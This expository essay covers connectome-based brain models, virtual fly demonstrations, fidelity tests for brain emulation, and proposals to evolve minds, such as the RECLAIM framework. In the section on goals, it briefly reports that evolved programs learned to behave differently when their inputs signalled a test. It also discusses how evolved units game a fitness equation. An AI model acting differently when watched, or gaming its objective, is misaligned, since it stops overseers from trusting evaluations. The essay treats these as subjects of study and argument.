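T4c is an example of a general problem. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studies it with pairs of artificial networks. A "teacher" network stands for the real brain. A "student" network has the same wiring but lacks the teacher's values for the properties of single neurons. The researchers train the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then check whether it also matches the rest.

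A network's wiring and task are often not enough to determine how it behaves, according to *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, another account of the theory. Recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity. The number of neurons required depends on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, the number of independent patterns it combines), not on the size of the network. If the activity of 1,000 neurons is always a mixture of three patterns, recordings from a few well-chosen neurons reveal how strong each pattern is. Adding 1,000 neurons that follow the same three patterns would not increase the number of recordings needed.

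Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested the idea on networks with the wiring of two fly circuits, one that controls a larva's movements and one that tracks the direction an adult is facing. They could predict the activity of unrecorded neurons far better than chance only when they used the connectome. The theory can also be used to choose which neurons to record first. The task is harder in a real fly because its brain contains mechanisms that the student's equations may lack, such as the neuropeptides in Usnea.

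Sparse wiring also makes it easier to predict a network's activity from its connections. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct their activity from a list of which neurons connect. The median correlation with the true activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did. When they also used rough estimates of the connection strengths, the median correlation was above 0.9 at every connection density.

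Another way to narrow down the unknowns is to stimulate neurons and measure how others respond. A fly's brain has nearly 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to test. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil and colleagues propose using the connectome to decide which pairs to measure. Only about 0.01% of pairs, or about two million, have a direct connection. Their method assumes that neurons without a direct connection have little direct effect on each other, which may be wrong for signals that spread chemically.

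### Virtual flies with bodies

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross presented it as a complete brain emulation in a simulated body. According to the brain-emulation charity Carboncopies, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the 2024 model and co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report, holds shares in Eon.

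Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest. It describes the fly as "very much a work-in-progress" and credits the connectome and earlier models, including that of Lappalainen and colleagues.

The connectome that Eon used covers only the fly's brain, so it leaves out the nerve cord that carries the brain's commands to the motor neurons that move the legs and wings. Andregg told Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that his team could not trace the motor neurons "because the body was not scanned". The team instead took brain activity known to accompany certain movements and connected it to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 65 segments. As with the whole-worm models, realistic movement is therefore weak evidence that the brain model is right.

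A virtual fly can move realistically without any of a fly's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one by Vaxenburg's team that walks, flies and makes rapid turns, controlled by an ordinary trained network. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, other researchers released a "digital sphinx", in which a network based on a worm's connectome controls a fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* presents it as a warning about using deep learning to model biology. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot produce a fly's gait. If a model's trained parts can make a fly's body work with a worm's connectome, they can also hide mistakes in a model of the fly's own brain.

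A newer connectome of a male fly covers the nerve cord as well as the brain, about 166,000 neurons in all. Its release led to a wave of online demonstrations in which virtual flies appeared to play video games and control a robot. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined those whose code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of these demonstrations lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement. In one, a fly that plays a rhythm game hardly used what it saw. Its creator said it was overtrained on a single piece of music and failed on others.

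### Choosing the level of detail with tests

Carboncopies responded to Eon's claim by calling for agreed definitions and measures of success. Two of its researchers, Linssen and Koene, had already proposed a way to set these for human brains. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025), they assume that emulating a person will eventually be possible and ask how the builders of an emulation should decide which details to include.

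Each added detail in a simulation takes more computation or work. Halving the time step typically doubles the computation, so going from 1 millisecond to one eighth of a millisecond would take about eight times as much. But steps that are too large can make neurons fire together when they should not. Builders also have to decide how many compartments to give each neuron, how precisely to store the strength of each synapse, and how much effort to spend on finding synapses that the scan missed. These choices affect one another, so builders have to make them together.

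Linssen and Koene propose that the builders of an emulation choose which abilities and patterns of activity matter, test the original person on them, and run the same tests on the emulation. The builders could then look for the version with the highest fidelity for a given budget.

Some of the tests measure activity in the network, including how often neurons fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are, and how closely groups of neurons are synchronised. Others are psychological tests of memory, language, planning and attention, along with questions about personal memories. The aim is to match the person, so an emulation of somebody with dyslexia should have dyslexia too, and one with a better memory than the original would be less faithful.

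The tests would be useful for purely technical choices. Builders can run the same model with different time steps and see whether its behaviour changes, which would expose problems like the one Merritt and colleagues found in their evolved agents. It is harder to decide which tests to include, how to combine their results and what score is good enough. Linssen and Koene expect different people and companies to make these choices differently. They call even a comprehensive set of tests "a necessary, but not sufficient criterion".

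### Telling a copy from an impostor

If a company claimed to have emulated a person but had actually trained a network on the person's diaries, messages and test results, some tests would expose the false claim more reliably than others.

| Test | Could the impostor pass? |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of memory and language | Yes, with training on similar tests |
| Memories that the person wrote down | Yes |
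| Unwritten memories that a friend can confirm | Only by guessing |
| Average firing rates and other statistics of brain activity | Yes, if the company fitted the network to them |
| Activity of particular neurons that the company never saw | Unlikely |
| Effects of silencing particular neurons | Very unlikely, unless the network resembles the brain inside |

A model that copies only the behaviour can pass any test its builders know about and can train it for, much as evolved programs exploit a fitness function. The best tests are therefore ones the builders have not seen. Interventions are especially useful because their effects depend on the internal mechanism. Shiu and colleagues' model predicted the effects of silencing individual cells. A network that had only learned when flies extend their proboscis could not do this, because it would have no such cells to silence.

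Work on other brains supports this. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compared networks fitted to recordings from the cortex. Generic networks were poor at predicting what would happen when experimenters switched neurons on or off in ways not included in the fitting, and networks with more biological constraints did better.

Researchers can also use interventions during training. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model by Cowley's team, who filmed courting flies after silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron. When the team trained the network on these flies, they switched off the corresponding unit. The network's activity later had a correlation of 35% with recordings from real neurons, though it was trained only on behaviour. The match is modest, but it shows that researchers can learn more about the mechanism from behaviour when they also disturb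 the brain.

These tests are much easier to do on flies than on people. Researchers can breed thousands of flies and silence one type of cell in each group, but nobody could do this to a person to check a copy. Scanning a person's brain would also destroy it, so testers would have to collect all the person's answers beforehand and keep some secret from the builders. Linssen and Koene suggest testing the emulation right after it starts running, because life without a biological body could soon change its personality.

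Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning which details matter in worms, fish and flies before attempting mammals. This order is sensible because researchers can perform the most demanding tests in these animals. But a successful fly model would not prove that the same level of detail is enough to model a person, whose memories may depend on processes that matter little to a fly's feeding reflex.

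### Medicine and the preservation of a person

Whether a model needs the right mechanism depends on its use. Some clinicians hope to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric disorders on emulated brains. Drugs act on receptors and other molecules, so a model without those molecules cannot predict a drug's effects, even if it reproduces behaviour accurately. For example, Shiu and colleagues' model could not help test a drug that blocks neuropeptides.

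A device that replaces a damaged part of the brain only needs to send the right signals to the surrounding tissue, just as an artificial leg does not need muscle fibres. But a device that copies the outputs without copying the mechanism could fail in situations its designers never tested. Research does not always require a complete mechanism either. A fly model with one adjustable value was detailed enough to suggest dozens of experiments, and its mistakes drew attention to what was missing.

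The case for copying the mechanism is stronger when the goal is to preserve a person. Neuroscientists think that synapses, the connections between neurons, store memories. Missing synapses could therefore erase or distort memories, as Linssen and Koene point out, and someone talking to the copy might never notice.

People who care mainly about how a copy seems to others may accept a less faithful one. Martine Rothblatt has proposed "mindfiles", digital records from which software could reconstruct a personality. A family might find such a copy comforting, but it would be a simulation in the narrow sense, and the records contain far less information than the brain. Even a perfect emulation would not settle whether the original person had survived, a dispute that Linssen and Koene leave aside. They also note that there is no agreement on which abilities would give an emulation moral status,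 so a test of fidelity cannot settle that question either.

### Brain-like AI before emulation

Fidelity also matters for safety. An emulation that behaves like a person for the same reasons a person does should have human motives and weaknesses, while an imitation may behave like a person only in familiar situations. Even a faithful emulation could be dangerous, because people can be dangerous and operators could speed it up or alter it.

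Nick Bostrom, who wrote a roadmap to whole-brain emulation with Anders Sandberg in 2008, warned in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that research aimed at emulation might produce "neuromorphic" AI first. Engineers could learn some of the brain's methods and build them into machines long before anyone can copy a whole brain. Such a machine might be very capable without having human motives, and its builders might not understand why it works. Work on emulation, a relatively safe technology, could therefore bring forward a less safe one.

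One possible response is to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg suggested in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that this order may be safer, although they considered this one of their weaker conclusions. The fly models suggest that this approach would be difficult. A scan does not supply the properties of the neurons, and recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn how to infer a neuron's function from its structure and molecules. That knowledge would be necessary for emulation, but it might also help people build brain-like AI.

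Others see the resemblance as an advantage. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values. Whether it would be depends on which parts of the brain engineers copy. A machine could use the brain's methods for vision or learning and still lack anything like compassion.

Brain research may also make little difference to AI. Today's leading systems are large networks trained mostly on text and other data that people produced, and their developers did not need a connectome. This weakens the argument that mapping brains will speed up AI, but it also means that capable and poorly understood AI has arrived before brain emulation.

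Partial knowledge of a brain does not always make a network harder to understand. Lappalainen and colleagues combined incomplete biological data with training, the kind of mixture that worried Bostrom, though on a tiny scale. Each unit in their network corresponds to a known type of cell, so they could compare the units with recordings and find the models in which Mi4 and Mi9 had swapped roles. Engineers who borrowed only a general principle from the brain would have no matching cells to check against.

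## Proposals to evolve minds, and the objection that nobody would understand them

Evolving a mind in a computer, like copying a brain, is a way to build one without first understanding intelligence. Natural selection produced intelligent animals without any such understanding, so a large enough genetic algorithm might do the same. Critics object that the people who ran the algorithm would not know how the resulting mind worked or what it would do.

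### The cost of repeating evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the case to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, and that if evolution can do that, people probably can too, before long.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two claims in this argument. The first is that intelligence can't be extremely hard to find, because a blind process found it, so engineers should be able to produce it by some method. The second is that a genetic algorithm on a fast enough computer could repeat what evolution did. Only the second is a proposal to evolve a mind, and they estimated how much computation that would take.

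They counted neurons because scoring an animal's intelligence would probably require simulating its brain. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, roughly 10⁵, the total would be 10²⁴, and a generous allowance for all other animals raises it to 10²⁵. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would mean running these neurons a billion times faster than real time, which is equivalent to simulating 10³⁴ neurons in real time.

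| Type of neuron model | Operations per second for one neuron | Total operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Neuron with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Detailed neuron with many compartments | 10⁹–10¹⁰ | 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, although their own figures put the lower end at about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. A machine a million times faster would still fall short of 10³⁴ by a factor of a trillion.

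A deliberate search could be much more efficient than natural evolution. Engineers don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. They can also reward intelligence directly, whereas natural selection often works against it because a clever brain uses a lot of energy and matures slowly. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether a deliberate search would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which would be enormous if intelligence could evolve only in a realistic physical world. Shulman and Bostrom think a simpler, purpose-built environment would probably work better.

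They doubted that the savings would be large enough. The broader claim that engineers could find some route to intelligence has held up better. The most capable AI systems are trained by gradient descent, and building them did not require repeating a billion years of evolution.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Both claims assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. We may not be able to infer this from our own existence, because even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who wondered how hard it was to evolve would live on one of those planets.

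How far this undermines the argument depends on an unsettled dispute about probability. In one example, someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of these people learns that their room number is ten or lower.

- On the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all the observers of their kind. Everyone has a low number after heads, but only 1% do after tails, so this person should favour heads by 100 to 1.
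- The self-indication assumption adds that a person's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers. That makes tails 100 times as likely to begin with, which cancels the evidence from the room number and leaves the two outcomes equal.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that evolution is easy, because easy evolution would produce far more observers like us. This holds almost regardless of what biologists discover, which many people find hard to accept. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence is no evidence of how hard evolution is, so we need other evidence.

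Some evidence from animal evolution is encouraging for these proposals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from us, as did crows. This suggests that getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal is not extremely hard. It doesn't show that the first nervous system was easy to evolve, or that a crow's kind of intelligence could develop into ours.

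Timing provides another clue. Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the share that have succeeded by time t is therefore:

(t/T)ⁿ

Suppose Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence took 4.4 billion to evolve. If that required n hard steps, the chance of finishing them this early, given that they were all finished while Earth was habitable, is 0.8ⁿ. This is 80% for one step, 21% for seven and about 1% for 20, so our arrival with a billion years to spare counts against a long series of hard steps. It doesn't rule out a few almost impossible ones, because on any planet where intelligence evolved, even those must have happened quickly enough to fit in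 the habitable period.

### The objection from opacity

Even if the search succeeded, the result might be hard to understand. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), a draft of a chapter that Cambridge University Press published in 2014, gives the example of a bank that uses an algorithm to assess mortgage applications. The algorithm isn't given applicants' race, yet it rejects black applicants who are as well qualified as the white applicants it accepts. If it is a complicated neural network or the product of a genetic algorithm, it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" it does this. With a decision tree, which works through a series of explicit questions, an auditor might discover that the algorithm uses past addresses in poor neighbourhoods.

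This contrast oversimplifies the difference between the methods. A decision tree with thousands of branches would be hard for anyone to follow, and a genetic algorithm can produce something transparent, such as the one-line scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google, although nobody expects a mind to be that simple.

The problem gets worse as a system becomes more general, because nobody can test it in every situation it will meet. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the example of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves but had good reason to expect them to lead to winning positions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that engineers would similarly have to verify what a general intelligence is trying to do. Deep Blue's programmers had written the part that searched for wins, whereas the makers of an evolved mind would have to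 find the corresponding part, if there was one.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, grants that evolving AI directly would eventually work, though it might take a computer the size of the Moon. He objects that people like the method because it spares them from having to understand intelligence, and that without this understanding they have no grounds for expecting a good outcome. He considers it bad not to know how one's AI works.

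An earlier chapter, Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), explains that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, but engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Thompson gave up that choice when he let a search pick any circuit that scored well. Yudkowsky thought the greatest danger was that researchers would wrongly believe a system was friendly and go ahead, since researchers who know they don't understand a system can hold back.

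When the forum LessWrong reran the 2008 essay, a reader objected that people can build things they don't understand, and routinely do in machine learning. This is true, but Yudkowsky had already accepted it, and it doesn't answer his point about predicting the outcome. Another reader suggested that some systems may be just a mass of details, with no deep insight to find. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view, that intelligence is "intelligible in principle". If so, the objection is to building minds before people understand them, and it would weaken as people came to understand them better.

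### Goals as by-products of selection

Even a mind that behaved perfectly throughout its evolution might not want what its makers wanted. Humans are the standard example. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of an organism's genes, but people don't make that their goal. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* imagines creatures that did. They would have no interest in sex with birth control, and would stop eating sweets as soon as sweets threatened their survival or reproduction.

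People want sex and sweet food for their own sake because those desires used to serve reproduction well enough. Where ripe fruit is the sweetest food available, a creature that seeks sweetness and one that seeks nourishment eat the same things and leave equally many offspring, so selection favors neither. They behave differently only once sweets are available.

Something similar happens in networks too simple to have goals. Fitzpatrick's agents, for example, told circles from diamonds by width rather than shape. More testing does not always help. Ofria's programs in Avida evolved to behave differently when their inputs indicated a test, and a mind could presumably do this much more flexibly.

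Some critics reject human evolution as a guide to AI. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* responds to the claim that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did by arguing that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* complains that evolution is "just not the same thing" as training a machine-learning system. These objections are reasonable when someone draws conclusions about gradient descent from human history, but they have less force against a proposal to evolve a mind, which would actually use selection.

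### What carries over to gradient descent

Most of the objection also applies to networks trained by gradient descent. Bostrom and Yudkowsky named neural networks alongside genetic algorithms, and MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* adds that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, also tends to be opaque. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, from the same supplement as the essay on ineffability, points out that gradient descent, like natural selection, can produce results without humans understanding intelligence.

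The basic point about goals also carries over. If two internal goals lead to the same outputs throughout training, the training error can't be used to tell them apart. The network may still learn different things under the two methods, because they search differently.

Gradient descent doesn't guarantee an orderly internal structure either. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* compares language models to evolved bodies, which look beautifully engineered until someone examines the details, and predicts that the models run on "all sorts of coincidences and hacks". In the case of the skull networks, the trained network was the disorderly one, which is a reason not to blame evolution in particular for disorder.

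Other difficulties arise mainly with evolution, such as hitchhiking mutations and, on physical hardware, reliance on effects that no diagram shows. If candidates compete to survive and reproduce, selection directly rewards staying alive, whereas ordinary training does not.

### RECLAIM, a proposal from 2026

*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (Zare, 2026) proposes to evolve intelligence without giving it a task. Ata Zare, of Nyenrode Business University, calls this change of approach the OMEGA Shift, "from Optimization and Maximization to Emergence through Generative Autopoiesis", where autopoiesis means self-maintenance. The framework, called RECLAIM, is a theoretical design, and the paper reports no experiments.

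The things that would evolve are small networks with feedback, called units, which start with between 5 and 50 nodes. They live on a grid across which four kinds of data flow: number sequences, text, regular waves and random noise. Each unit tries to predict the data that will reach it next. Its energy E changes at every step:

E(t+1) = E(t) + αCV − βK − γ

C = (number of input values / number of active nodes) × e^(−error)

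V is the amount of data the unit processes, K is the amount of computation it does, and γ is the cost of staying alive. The researcher chooses α, β and γ. C is high when a unit predicts accurately with few nodes. For example, suppose the input has 16 values, α, V and γ are all 1, and every unit starts with 10 units of energy:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Active nodes | 4 | 1 |
| Prediction error | 0.1 | 3 |
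| C | 3.62 | 0.80 |
| Cost of computation (βK) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Change in energy per step | +1.62 | −0.40 |
| Result | Can reproduce after 7 steps | Dies after 25 steps |

A unit whose energy reaches zero disappears. A unit with twice the starting energy can split that energy with a mutated copy of itself, which occupies an empty neighbouring cell. During a unit's life, connections grow stronger when they are active during processing that gains the unit energy, so early luck can determine what the unit specialises in.

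Units can also feed on one another's outputs. Zare expects this to create a food chain in which some units compress raw data, others find patterns in the compressed data, and each must keep adapting to the rest. Zare also predicts that analogy, curiosity and separate fast and slow ways of thinking would eventually emerge. The first planned experiment is more modest and would test, for example, whether units specialise and learn to avoid noise.

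Zare argues that units could not game a human's goal as evolved programs do, because the energy equation does not refer to one. Zare concedes that the equation plays the role of a fitness function, but likens it to gravity rather than to a teacher marking an exam. Unlike gravity, however, the equation was designed to produce something. Zare has to block several ways for units to cheat it, including shrinking to a single node, keeping nodes just active enough to be useful, and memorising short patterns. Zare also admits that selection might favour simple survival strategies over complex thought, so anyone who runs the system hoping for intelligence still wants something the equation doesn't measure.

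Zare also hopes to make harmful behaviour "energetically unsustainable". But nothing in the equation takes energy from a unit for harming people, and Zare leaves open whether complex units could develop goals of their own.

### Whether a niche explains an individual

Zare describes the black-box problem as "transformed, not solved", and does not expect anyone to understand a mature population by reading its connections. Researchers would instead ask, as ecologists do, which pressures produced the population and which niches its members fill. They could also trace each unit's lineage.

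A simple example shows what this kind of explanation leaves out. Two units predict a wave that repeats the values 0, 1, 0, −1. Unit X predicts the next value by reversing the sign of the value two steps earlier. Unit Y uses the same earlier value but predicts −1 if it was positive, 1 if it was negative and 0 if it was zero. Both are always right, and if their networks use the same amount of energy to run, they gain the same net energy.

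| Last two values | Correct next value | Unit X predicts | Unit Y predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 (the usual wave) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5, 0 (a wave of half the strength) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 1.3, 0 (the usual wave with a faulty reading) | −1 | −1.3 | −1 |

An ecologist would correctly say that both units specialise in regular waves, but couldn't tell from this that Y will fail on weaker waves or that faulty readings will mislead X. The history might help if, say, X's ancestors had survived a period of weak waves. Otherwise someone has to test each unit or work out its rule. Zare accepts this limit and says RECLAIM offers an understanding of the pressures that shaped behaviour "rather than behavioral predictability".

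A researcher who understands the niches can still predict what happens to a population. For example, if the researcher turned off the waves, units that could process nothing else would die out. Knowing this would help in managing an ecology, but much less in deciding whether to trust one of its members. It might not apply to another run either, since Zare predicts that separate runs will produce genetically dissimilar populations.

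Zare also considers the causes in RECLAIM more transparent than those in a gradient-trained network, because the researcher knows the rules of variation and selection. But the developers of a gradient-trained network also know its update rule and error function. In both cases, the hard part is working out what those rules have produced.

### Studying evolved brains as biologists study animals

Neuroevolution researchers have a better defence, which is to study a brain's evolutionary history as well as examine the brain directly. *What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution?* argues that brains can be fully understood only as products of evolution, because some of their structures are leftovers and others evolved under pressures that an observer would not guess from the finished brain.

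The chapter describes simulated agents that had to find a feeding area, stay there to eat, and avoid poison. Their networks had between 6 and 41 hidden neurons. Researchers lesioned the networks and tested what each neuron responded to. They found that successful networks had one or a few "command neurons", which switched the agent from travelling to foraging when it ate its first piece of food. Selection favoured these neurons because agents that kept the two activities separate found food faster and ate less poison. Crayfish and sea slugs also have command neurons.

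Here the evolutionary explanation does help us understand an individual agent. It suggests that an agent facing two conflicting tasks may contain a switch, and a lesion test can then show which neuron is the switch. Without that test, the explanation would be only a plausible story. Yudkowsky notes that biologists once made many mistakes by imagining what they would do in evolution's place, and did not begin to correct them systematically until the 1960s.

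The method also has limits in very small networks. In evolved walking circuits of three to five neurons, researchers could assign functions to some components, but others "remained opaque as supporting interneurons". Other researchers evolved networks to find rewards in a maze. The solutions varied and were hard to interpret, but switching off one mechanism at a time still revealed something about its role.

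RECLAIM's units would start at about the size of networks that researchers can analyse individually, such as Beer's circle-catching agent, which had 14 neurons. But Zare expects complex thought to come from interactions among hundreds of thousands of units, so explaining each one would not explain the mind they formed together.

### The candidates that a search discards

Thompson discarded almost every circuit he tested. This raises no moral question because such circuits have no feelings, but discarding minds in the same way would be harder to defend.

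Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a being's moral status depends on what it can do and experience, not on what it is made of or how it came into existence. On their view, a system that could feel pain would have some moral status even without language or higher reasoning, just as a mouse does, and it would be wrong to hurt it without a strong reason. If they are right, a population of evolved minds that could suffer would matter morally, including the members that scored badly.

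Zare does not claim that RECLAIM's units would be conscious, but suggests that a mature ecology could be a good place to investigate the question. By then, very many units would have run out of energy and disappeared. Describing their niches would not settle whether any had suffered, because that depends on what happened inside each one.
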